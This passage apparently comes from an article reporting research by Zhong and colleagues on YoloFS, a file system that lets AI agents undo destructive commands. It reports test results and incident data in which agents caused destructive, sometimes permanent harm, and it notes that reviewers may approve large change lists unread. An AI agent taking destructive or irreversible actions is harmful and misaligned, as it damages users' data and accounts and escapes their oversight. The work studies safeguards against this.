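In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in a temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without it, and needed the user less.

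Undo might also reduce mistaken overrides. An operator who sees an agent do something strange could let it finish and inspect the result, instead of stopping an action that may be right. Zhong and colleagues did not measure this. People could also approve the final review without reading it, especially if it lists hundreds of changed files.

Some actions can't be undone. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether victims recovered what they had lost, the harm was at least partly permanent, though public reports probably overrepresent disasters. A file system can restore a deleted folder, but it can't take back a sent email or make a stolen password secret again, so actions with these results still need a check before they happen.
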